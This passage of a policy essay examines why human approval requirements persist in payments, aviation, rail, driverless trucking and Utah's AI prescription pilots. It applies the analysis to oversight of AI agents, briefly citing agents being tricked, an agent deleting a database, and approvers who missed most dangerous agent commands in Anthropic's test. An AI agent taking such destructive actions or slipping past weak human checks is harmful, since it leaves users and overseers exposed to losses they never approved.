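If Maria is present, she signs the cart herself, which is ordinary approval of a single purchase. In her absence, the intent mandate is a stronger form of plan approval than most. Software can check whether €140 is less than €150 without any judgement, so the mandate caps the loss, L in the break-even condition, at €150 even if the agent has been tricked. But Maria's signature can't prevent the agent from buying tickets for the wrong date if she left the date out, or from a fraudulent seller if she named no sellers.

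### Whether the law accepts consent in advance

European law accepts several forms of advance consent, but none fits Maria's mandate well. SCA must produce a code tied to a specific amount and payee, and "at most €150, from any seller" specifies neither. Customers can approve a batch of payments at once, but only for a known total and named payees. Maria could add a ticket seller to her list of trusted payees, and her bank may then let the agent pay that seller without confirmation. That would work for a shop she uses often, but the exemption doesn't cap the amount.

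Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) look like a more promising route, since they can skip SCA once the customer has set up a mandate. Berryman, who works in payment authentication, reads the new regulation as closing this route to most agents (*An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, 2026). When a customer tells an agent to buy something, the customer triggers the payment, not the merchant. The customer must also give the mandate to the merchant, but an agent's mandate normally goes to the agent. Card systems can label an agent's purchase as merchant-initiated, but the label doesn't change the payment's legal status.

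On this reading, customers can give a standing mandate to a particular merchant, but they can't use this route to authorise an agent to choose the merchant. A merchant is an identifiable business that has a contract with the customer and can give a refund, whereas it is much less clear who should pay if an agent chooses badly. That is a reason to be stricter about agents, even though an agent is supposed to be on the customer's side and the merchant wants the customer's money.

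British regulators are more openly considering delegation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework for AI agents in finance that covers their identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) describes guidance from November in which the FCA tells firms whose agents move money or start transactions to work out which of these activities need authorisation. Neither the plan nor the guidance is a decision that a signed mandate can replace confirmation of each payment.

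### Why the step has lasted

Firms outside the EEA often don't use SCA, which is the best evidence that it needed a legal duty. The technology is available to them, and their customers suffer more fraud, but a shop that adds the step alone risks losing sales to one that doesn't. Inside the EEA, every competitor has to ask customers for approval, and this equal burden has protected the step for years, much as the economic argument predicts.

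It matters just as much that banks, which can refuse a payment, lose money when they skip the check. They rarely use the low-risk exemption from SCA for credit transfers, which the EBA and ECB interpret as caution. Where customers bore most of the losses, banks had less reason to intervene, and tricking customers made up a growing share of fraud. Criminals would probably have turned to such tricks anyway, but the pattern is what one would expect if firms guard most carefully against their own losses.

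The exemptions reduced the pressure for repeal by removing the approval step from billions of small purchases. The low-risk exemption also gives banks a reason to keep fraud down, because a bank that allows too much fraud has to start asking its customers to approve these payments again.

Competition among banks has also weakened SCA less than it might weaken other approval steps. Banks gain by making confirmation quicker, and a fingerprint scan that takes one second proves the customer's identity at least as well as a code that takes twenty. Quicker confirmation does undermine the step's other purpose, which is to make the customer read the amount and the payee. Approving an AI agent's command consists mostly of reading it, so competition to speed up approval might do more damage there.

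Another advantage of SCA is that banks don't have to pay customers like Maria to confirm payments on their phones. A firm supervising its own agents would have to pay its approvers, and that pay was most of the cost in the earlier worked example.

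## Two pilots and two-person train crews

Airlines and railroads pay their second person for every hour of the trip, whereas banks get their customers to confirm payments for free. Airliners have at least two pilots, and most American freight trains still carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor. Companies in both industries have asked regulators for permission to use only one person. The outcomes are good evidence on whether a rule can keep an expensive human in place.

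Two-person crews are weaker evidence about approval, because a crew member isn't an approver. Copilots fly part of the trip themselves, and conductors keep track of the cars, talk to dispatchers and deal with breakdowns. A plane rarely has to wait for the copilot's consent, so the delay (d in the break-even condition) is close to zero, and the airline pays mainly for the person's time. Cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's actions and decisions, is the part of the job closest to approval. The work moves at a human pace, which usually gives one pilot time to see what the other is doing.

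### One pilot awake in cruise

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Long flights carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about a cheaper arrangement, extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Both pilots would be at the controls for takeoff and landing, but in cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone. A later step, single-pilot operations (SiPO), would leave only one pilot on board.

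EASA commissioned a study of whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit. The resulting *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on earlier research, a large survey of pilots, interviews with industry and two simulator experiments. The experiments assumed the resting pilot would be away for 150 minutes.

In a normal cockpit, a pilot who falls ill has a colleague in the next seat. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. No existing instrument does as well, because a colleague can notice sweating or an odd input and ask a question. A flight attendant could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

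Being alone for so long is also tiring. In one of the experiments, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping pilot is a poor backup at first. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the resting pilot must wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask. In the simulator, sleep inertia had no apparent effect on performance, but few pilots took part. Crews did report trouble working as a team again after an interrupted rest. If software calls an approver only when something looks wrong, the approver must likewise catch up on the task before they can judge the request.

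The lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated failure, the pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no replacement for the rest of what a second pilot does. They concluded in June 2025 that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

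Accident records give more direct support for the second pilot. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American data from the 1980s. On charter and other on-demand commercial flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacity led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely every time. The figures are old, and small charter planes differ from airliners in many ways, but few approval steps have comparable evidence in their favour.

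### Who has to prove what

EASA's study found that nobody had shown flying with one pilot in cruise to be as safe as flying with two, though it did not find that it was more dangerous. The lack of proof was enough to stop the proposal because EASA puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the pilot. For example, the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not count those systems in the proposal's favour. If EASA had needed to prove that the second pilot was necessary, the manufacturers would have benefited from withholding those details.

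The burden of proof matters most when accidents are rare. Suppose that airliners with two pilots have one fatal accident in five million flights. To show with 95 percent confidence that eMCO flights are no worse, airlines would have to fly about 15 million of them without a fatal accident. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the accident rate.) At 1,000 such flights a day, this would take 41 years. Proving that eMCO is slightly more dangerous would take just as long, so whichever side has to supply the proof usually loses.

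This protects the second person's job whether or not that person is useful, since accident statistics can't show the difference. The rule also prevents the flights that would produce the statistics. EASA's next steps partly address this problem. It will concentrate on developing and testing "smart cockpit" technology on flights that still have two pilots, including systems that reduce workload and monitor a pilot's alertness. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves beneficial on those flights. Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency had already made clear in January 2025 that the cockpit would have to change first.

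A firm could test a replacement for human approval in the same way, by running an automated check alongside its human approvers and comparing what each catches. Anthropic did something similar with its paid testers.

But the burden of proof protects approvers much less than pilots, because agents act so often. If one action in 10,000 is harmful with human approval, a firm needs only about 30,000 unapproved actions without harm to show that its agents do no worse alone. Agents that take 100,000 actions a day would reach that number in about seven hours, provided that someone notices any harm. The evidence would take as long to collect as it does in aviation only for rare disasters.

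### What the second pilot costs

Rutten and colleagues expect little economic gain from eMCO. Airlines would have to pay for new systems and training, and the researchers assume that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. Airlines would save much more if regulators relaxed those limits and let two pilots take turns sleeping on routes that now need three or four pilots.

Suppose a copilot costs an airline €150 per flight hour, including training and benefits. On a two-hour flight with 150 passengers, that comes to €300, or €2 per passenger. If an extra pilot on a ten-hour flight with 300 passengers costs €250 an hour, that comes to about €8 per passenger. Few people would switch airlines over either amount, although €2 can be a noticeable part of the profit on a cheap ticket.

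These costs go toward protecting many people at once. Rutten and colleagues explain that regulators allow single-pilot flights in some small aircraft partly because fewer people would die in a crash. A large airliner has a much higher L in the break-even condition for about the same cost, so a second pilot can be worthwhile even if they prevent very few accidents.

### How American train crews shrank to two

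American freight trains had about five crew members in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). No federal regulation set a minimum crew size in those years, and railroads cut crews as technology took over more of the work. The large railroads then kept two-person crews for about three decades without a federal rule, probably in large part because of their union contracts.

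In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the U.S. rail safety regulator, began reviewing crew sizes the next month. In 2016 it proposed a minimum crew of two, with exceptions, but admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed to the disaster.

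The FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019, during the first Trump administration, because the data did not show that one-person trains were less safe. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. The FRA proposed a new rule in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favour.

The final version, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), requires by default two crew members who travel with the train. A conductor who stays on the ground and helps only occasionally does not count, so a railroad cannot meet this requirement by sharing one such conductor among several trains to save money. Firms save money in much the same way when they have one person watch many AI agents.

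The exceptions depend on the size of the railroad and on what it carries:

- Small and regional railroads may keep one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect, even with hazardous cargo.
- They may also start new one-person operations without certain hazardous materials. In both cases they must notify the FRA, adopt safety procedures and fit an alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer stops responding.
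- The largest railroads, and smaller ones that want to start carrying those hazardous materials with one person, need the FRA's approval first. They have to submit a risk assessment and show that the operation is "as safe or safer" than it would be with two people.

Six railroads and two trade associations asked the courts to strike down the rule. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The trade associations said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*.

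Some railroads are trying the approval process instead. PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026) describes petitions from First Coast Railroad and Georgia Central Railway. The FRA invited comments on them until May 14, 2026. Both railroads probably want to carry hazardous materials, since small railroads otherwise need only give notice. The railroads had told the court that the "as safe or safer" standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The judges found no support for that claim. The FRA's decisions on such petitions are the best test of it. If the agency refuses every petition for years, the exception will have no practical effect.

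### A cheap rule with no measured benefit

The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, or about $0.9 million a year. Alerters account for two thirds of this, and most of the rest is paperwork. The estimate includes no wages for second crew members, because the large railroads already run trains with two people.

The estimate therefore leaves out what the railroads could save by using one-person crews. Cutting 1,000 conductors who cost $100,000 a year each, for example, would save $100 million a year. The actual savings could be higher or lower, but companies probably wouldn't go to court over $0.9 million a year. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, considered this omission one of two reasons to strike down the rule. The majority replied that railroads could still obtain these savings by showing that one-person crews were safe. It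 also pointed out that net wages made up only about $2 million of the cost estimate for the FRA's 2016 proposal, which was as high as $27.7 million. Leaving out wages therefore explains little of the drop to $6.6 million.

The FRA did not quantify the benefits because it lacked the data. Branch objected that the agency could not name any accident that happened because a train had one crew member instead of two. The FRA cited a 41 percent rise in the rate of accidents from human error between 2013 and 2022, but most trains had at least two people on board in those years, so the rise is little evidence of whether a second person helps.

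The better evidence was about particular tasks. A second person can set the hand brakes on a stopped train, or help clear a crossing so that an ambulance can get through. According to the FRA, positive train control, a system that automatically prevents some collisions and derailments, does not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. One former engineer testified that when a child stayed on the track despite the horn and bell, the conductor ran out onto the front of the engine to warn the child. The engineer credited him with saving the child's life. Such accounts show that a conductor sometimes prevents a death, but not how often.

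A benefit can be too small to measure and still be worth the money. Suppose a conductor costs $700 per trip and a disaster on the scale of Lac-Mégantic costs $2 billion. Conductors then pay for themselves if they prevent one such disaster for every 2.9 million or so trips. The few railroads that use one-person crews could never provide enough data to confirm or rule out an effect of that size.

The FRA reached opposite decisions in 2019 and 2024, though the evidence on crew size itself had changed little. By 2024 it had new concerns about longer trains and rising accident rates, and it gave more weight to older research on how crews work together. But the clearest difference was in who had to prove their case. In 2019 the FRA wanted data showing that one-person trains were less safe before it would regulate, while in 2024 it decided that railroads wanting smaller crews should have to show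 that those crews were as safe. The majority accepted this, reasoning that an agency doesn't have to wait for accidents before it acts.

### Trucks are outside the rule

The Association of American Railroads also submitted a study on how automation could give trucks a labour-cost advantage over trains. The crew rule burdens all railroads equally but doesn't apply to trucking companies, so railroads could lose freight to trucks with nobody on board. If trucks cause more deaths per ton of freight than trains, the rule could make transport more dangerous overall.

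The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit gave the study little weight because the study assumes that every train must have two people and so ignores the approval process. A more basic weakness in the argument is that conductors add little to the cost of moving each load. Suppose a conductor costs $700 for a ten-hour trip and a truck driver costs $400. On a train carrying 100 truckloads of freight, removing the conductor saves $7 per load, while removing the driver from a truck saves $400. Driverless trucks would therefore be a serious threat to railroads with or without the crew rule.

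A conductor costs more per load on a short train. With only ten loads, the cost rises to $70 each, so small railroads have a better argument for an exception.

Competition from alternatives the rule doesn't cover is a much greater danger to human approval of AI agents, because approvers can account for most of the cost of a job, as in the earlier example with 100 approvals. If a law required accounting firms to approve every step their agents took, many clients would probably run an agent themselves. Legislators can avoid this by applying the requirement to the action instead of the industry, as the EU did with online payments. A freight equivalent would require a person to accompany hazardous materials on both trains and trucks.

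### Why the second person has stayed

Evidence of safety helps explain why airlines still have two pilots, but the rule requiring two-person train crews survived without any measured benefit. A human requirement can evidently last without strong evidence in its favour if its opponents have none either. Requiring human approval of AI agents' actions is harder to defend, because opponents can point to Anthropic's experiment, in which software stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did.

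Unions probably matter a great deal on the railroads. SMART-TD (2025), a large rail union, describes how its lawyer defended the crew rule in court alongside the government's. In Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025), the FRA's deputy administrator says the agency must remove ten regulations for every new one. It had 57 deregulatory efforts under way in June 2025, but surprisingly, it still defended a crew rule from the Biden administration. The engineers' union, BLET, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for defending the rule. Political support from rail workers is a plausible reason, although none of these sources shows what persuaded the administration.

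Unions did not stop train crews from shrinking from five people to two, though, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* points out that Congress declined to set a minimum crew size by law. AI approvers have even less organised support. Programmers mostly find permission prompts annoying, and few would campaign to keep them. Doctors are more likely to defend their role because they have a licence and an income to protect, so California's law on insurers' refusals of care has better-organised defenders than a prompt in a coding tool.

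Useful work also protects crew members' jobs. A railroad that removes the conductor has to find another way to set the hand brakes and inspect a broken-down train, whereas an agent finishes sooner without a person who only approves its commands. Doing the work probably also helps people stay competent. Pilots who fly part of each trip get some of the practice that, according to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers of automated systems gradually lose.

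Public fear also plays a part, since a crash can kill many people at once and is widely reported. Regulators took up crew sizes a month after the Lac-Mégantic derailment. The thousands of supportive comments are weaker evidence of public opinion, because unions and rail workers had good reason to write in. People may come to have the same fear of AI agents that control medical equipment or power grids, but they are less likely to fear the deletion of a database. After the PocketOS accident, Railway gave users a window to undo deletions rather than requiring a human to approve them.

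International standards probably help keep the second pilot. An airline that wants to fly from Paris to Tokyo with a smaller crew needs approval from both the European and Japanese authorities, so it gains little from persuading only one of them. American railroads don't face this constraint on most of their routes, and the crew rule survived anyway. For AI agents, national differences weaken an approval requirement because a firm can often move its computing abroad, unless the action has to go through a local intermediary such as a bank.

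The cost per customer may be the most useful explanation for anyone designing an approval requirement. Companies would like to save €2 per passenger or $7 per load, but few customers would leave over amounts that small. Approving every action of an AI agent costs far more relative to the price of the work. Requiring approval for only five of an agent's 100 actions costs €2.50 in approvers' pay. That is 2.5% of the price of a €100 job, the same share as the copilot's €2 on an €80 ticket.

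## Driverless vehicles and prescriptions, where the human stays until the system has a record

Aviation regulators asked for proof that flying with one pilot during cruise is as safe as flying with two, but no airline had a realistic way to supply it. A staged rule requires a human at first and sets in advance the test the system must pass for that requirement to lapse. In 2026 California adopted such a rule for driverless trucks, and Utah began testing one for prescription renewals by AI.

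Utah's rule is a true human-approval requirement, because in its first stage a physician must approve each prescription renewal before it goes out. California's first stage requires monitoring by a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong but doesn't approve the truck's actions in advance.

### How California let trucks drive alone

California already had driverless taxis, but until April 2026 it banned autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, which kept out heavy freight trucks. Labour groups wanted a human in the cab however good the technology became. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill requiring one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Mishra (2026) reports for Reuters that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had been working since then on rules to lift the ban.

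Freight companies tested elsewhere in the meantime. *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026) reports that California had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deployment.

The DMV announced its new rules on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A trucking company now goes through three steps:

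1. It tests its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver.
2. It tests them for another 500,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.
3. It applies to carry freight commercially and submits a "safety case", a document that explains how the system works and gives evidence that it is safe.

Up to 400,000 miles in each testing stage can come from other states if the conditions are comparable and the company supplies equivalent safety data, so only 200,000 of the million miles have to be in California. The trucks may not carry oversize loads, bulk liquids or hazardous materials that require warning placards, and they have to avoid most streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. These limits reduce the harm a single crash could do.

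The million-mile requirement can be met quickly, since 50 trucks that each drive 500 miles a day would finish each stage in 20 days. The rules set no maximum number of crashes, so completing the miles isn't enough to pass. The law firm Covington explains that the DMV must be satisfied that the trucks pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules leave undefined. How long the driver stays therefore depends mostly on how strictly officials judge the safety case.

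The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, promised to fight the rules in court. In Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026), the union's California leaders say that the legislature should decide something this sweeping, that the change threatens drivers' livelihoods, and that companies "still won't fully disclose safety data". Representatives of two companies that develop self-driving trucks responded, but neither mentioned the jobs. Daniel Goff of Kodiak AI said the rules provide transparency and strong state oversight, and Earl Adams Jr. of PlusAI promised more efficient and safer freight.

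The union's complaint about procedure is partly fair, because the legislature voted to keep a human in the cab and an agency then allowed vehicles without one. But the governor vetoed that bill, and a veto is also part of the legislative process. The new rules partly address the union's concern about safety data by requiring companies to report collisions, system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles to the DMV. This helps the public only if the DMV publishes the reports.

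### Whether competition or safety evidence changed the rule

In FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*, Adams, who was chief counsel of the federal truck safety agency before he joined PlusAI, gives a more flattering account of the delay. He recalls that California's regulators knew in 2021 that they would need rules for commercial vehicles. They held public sessions in 2023, published a draft in 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. Adams has reason to be polite about officials whose permission his company needs, but the dates suggest that California was not simply reacting to a sudden loss of business.

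But there was commercial pressure from the whole region. Federal rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off. Dallas to Los Angeles is about 1,440 miles, or 24 hours of driving at 60 mph. With two rest periods, a lone human driver needs about 44 hours, while a driverless truck could make the trip in little more than 24. If California requires a driver, the company has to put one on board at the state line or pay one for the whole trip. A ban in one large state therefore makes driverless trucks less valuable in neighbouring states, which gives companies more reason to press that state to lift it.

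Evidence that the trucks are safe seems to have mattered less. The ban prevented companies from building a record on California's roads, and the DMV cited no crash figures from anywhere else in its announcement, though it did discuss opening the California market and supporting the industry's growth. If a safety record had persuaded the DMV, it would probably have mentioned it. California probably lifted the ban mostly because of competition, and it attached conditions out of concern about safety.

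California accepts miles driven in other states, which also lets the most permissive states produce the evidence that stricter ones later use when they relax their rules. A cautious state can wait while others take the early risk, but it then has to rely on tests it didn't design.

### What Waymo's record can and can't show

Driverless passenger cars have a much longer record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports an analysis by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance, Waymo's cars would have had 180, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

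Deaths are much rarer. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each traffic death, so human drivers would cause only three or four deaths in 270 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would be only modest evidence that driverless cars prevent them.

The same Fortune article reports that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

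The lapse is compatible with the 82 percent figure, because a car can be safer than a human on ordinary trips and still handle an unusual one badly. But if one car misreads a closure, others with the same software may too, whereas human drivers usually don't repeat each other's mistakes. This is especially worrying for trucks, which spend most of their time on freeways and take longer to stop. Regulators can learn little about trucks from Waymo's record on city streets.

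Waymo and its competitors still employ people to help the cars remotely. California's rules set training and licensing standards for two such jobs. A remote driver can operate the vehicle, while a remote assistant advises it and leaves the driving to the software. In a typical case, the software can't determine whether the car may pass a stopped van, so it sends the assistant camera images and a question, and the assistant answers or suggests a path.

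That is a form of monitoring, because the car brakes, turns and changes lanes without waiting for approval. It couldn't wait, because a car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet a second and would travel nearly 1,000 feet if an assistant took ten seconds to answer. The arrangement comes close to approval only when the car stops and waits for an answer. Even then, the software determines when to request help, so the assistant can't help if the software is wrong but its confidence is too high to trigger a request.

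### Prescriptions that a physician must approve, for now

In January 2026 an AI system from the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system's list has 192 drugs, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The law normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule for one company for a limited time, to learn whether the rule is still needed.

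The patient proves their identity, photographs the label on the medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), removes the physician in phases:

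1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, the system sends the renewal itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The office later lengthened the first phase. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's agreement before it can advance. Under the old count, the system could have qualified mainly on blood pressure pills and then started renewing blood thinners on its own after handling only a few blood thinner prescriptions.

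Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal in 72 and referred 28 to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations (91 percent) and wanted more information on the rest. They considered about nine of the 28 referrals overly cautious. A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and usually found the information sufficient. Counting a renewal as accepted if either physician accepted it, which is a lenient standard, raises the acceptance rate to 97 percent.

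The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months in, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefit. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. Seven months after the launch, a physician still had to approve every renewal.

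### What doctors object to

In April, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to immediately suspend the program, which the board had learned of only after its launch. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision in which a physician can adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

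State officials refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer about patients in phase one, but it doesn't address the board's larger concern about what happens once the physician is gone. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

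Doctronic's founders replied that "the status quo is the biggest risk", in a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. They cite 125,000 American deaths a year among people who don't take their medicine as prescribed. But one founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes only about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the drug. Faster renewals could therefore prevent at most some of about 37,500 deaths a year. That could still be a large benefit, and the board doesn't weigh it in its letter.

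Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised two other problems, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient, and vendors may change a tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The state now says companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves. The second problem is harder to fix, because a safety record covers only the version of the software that produced it. California partly addresses this by requiring new test miles after certain changes to a vehicle's permit.

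It is also unclear how federal law applies. The Food and Drug Administration is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, but Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought its permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story.

### Choosing the pass mark

The Doctronic contract lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it gives no figure that counts as passing. Utah's later agreements do:

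| System | Record needed before the human steps back | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless trucks in California | 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then 500,000 without, before commercial use | No "unreasonable risk" |
| Doctronic, renewals of common drugs | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | No figure in the contract |
| Legion Health, renewals of psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | Over 98 percent agreement with physicians |
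| Nolla Health, new prescriptions for acne | Hundreds of cases, each reviewed by two physicians | At least 95 percent agreement, and no missed case that called for a human |

Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate is well below the 98 percent that Legion's test requires. The comparison is a little unfair, because Doctronic covers many more drugs and its figure counts a request for more information as disagreement. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for the medical board, also says that reviewers agree with Doctronic's system as often as they agree with each other. If two physicians agree only about 91 percent of the time, a human doctor would fail a 98 percent test too. Regulators who required 98 percent for a broad range of drugs would in effect make physician review permanent.

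A worse problem with using agreement as a test is that careless approvers make the system look safe. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 percent of renewals. If physicians notice 60 percent of those errors, they disagree in 3 percent of cases, and the system fails at 97 percent agreement. If they notice only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, they disagree in 0.7 percent of cases, and the system passes at 99.3 percent. The rule therefore removes careless approvers sooner than careful ones, and the company that employs them usually wants them removed.

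Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9 percent of renewals, so they were evidently not approving everything. But regulators shouldn't assume such scrutiny when they write a staged rule. They could plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Outcomes such as hospital visits would be a better test of the system than reviewers' agreement with it, though they take longer to appear.

### Why a clean record says little about disasters

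Even an honest record without a single failure can show only that the failure rate is probably below some level. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when n × p is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The figure of 15 million airline flights comes from this rule of thumb.

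After 250 renewals without a harmful error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or one patient in 83. After 1,250, it could be as high as 0.24 percent. These limits are useful for common mistakes, but a drug interaction that kills one patient in 50,000 would almost certainly not appear in so few renewals.

Suppose human truck drivers have one fatal crash every 50 million miles. A company that completes its 500,000 driverless miles without a fatal crash has shown only that its trucks have fewer than one per 167,000 miles, so their rate could still be up to 300 times the human rate. To show that its trucks are no worse than people, it would need 150 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take the 50 trucks in the earlier example more than 16 years. As with smaller airline crews, the company can prove this only by operating without the human.

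The calculation also assumes that future trials resemble past ones and that failures are independent. Neither assumption is safe for software. A record built in dry weather is weak evidence of how a truck will drive in snow, and one bad update can affect every truck on the same day.

A staged rule for AI agents would face the same difficulty, because nearly all of an agent's actions are routine. Suppose an agent completes a million actions without harm. If 0.8 percent of them were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the record would include only 8,000 irreversible actions, and the failure rate for such actions could still be as high as about one in 2,700. With the costs in the earlier worked example, approval stops being worthwhile to society once that rate is below about one in 19,000, and the agent would need about 58,000 irreversible actions without a failure to establish that. A popular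 coding agent could reach that number quickly, so regulators could plausibly let the requirement lapse for losses of around €100,000. For a possible loss of €100 million, the agent would need 58 million irreversible actions without a failure.

The rule should therefore count each kind of action separately, as Utah now does with groups of medicines. It works best for errors that are frequent and easy to count, such as card fraud. Where errors are rare or go unnoticed, a clean record is not a good reason for regulators to end the requirement.

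### Bringing the human back

Regulators who can't rule out disasters before approving a system need to be able to restrict it or withdraw approval later. California's DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, and it can revoke the company's permit. Utah can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot at any time. For systems that prescribe new treatments, such as Nolla Health's, a severe adverse event automatically returns every case to physician review. An automatic trigger is more reliable than a discretionary power because it doesn't depend on officials being willing to disrupt a popular service.

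Going back to humans also requires enough people who can do the job. If a human driver could give 100 rides a week, Waymo would need about 5,000 of them to replace its software. In November, California barred the driverless cars from the freeways rather than asking for human drivers, and passengers had to make other arrangements. Doctronic could restore physician approval more easily, because it already runs a telehealth service with more than 100 physicians in Utah. But one founder, Adam Oskowitz, hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients each, which would leave them little time to go back to approving every renewal.

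Utah is already extending the approach. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three pilots approved by October that could end with AI providing care plans and medication without human review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state had about 40 more proposals to evaluate when it briefed the medical board. These pilots still start with physician approval, but the companies that join them are working toward operating without it.

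## Trading and weapons, where a slower rival loses

In electronic trading and in combat, a delay of much less than a day can eliminate the entire benefit of acting, because a faster rival takes the trade or fires first. By contrast, a patient loses little by waiting a day for a physician to approve a prescription renewal. If competition removes human approval from any activity, it will most likely be from trading and combat.

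### Why nobody approves each order

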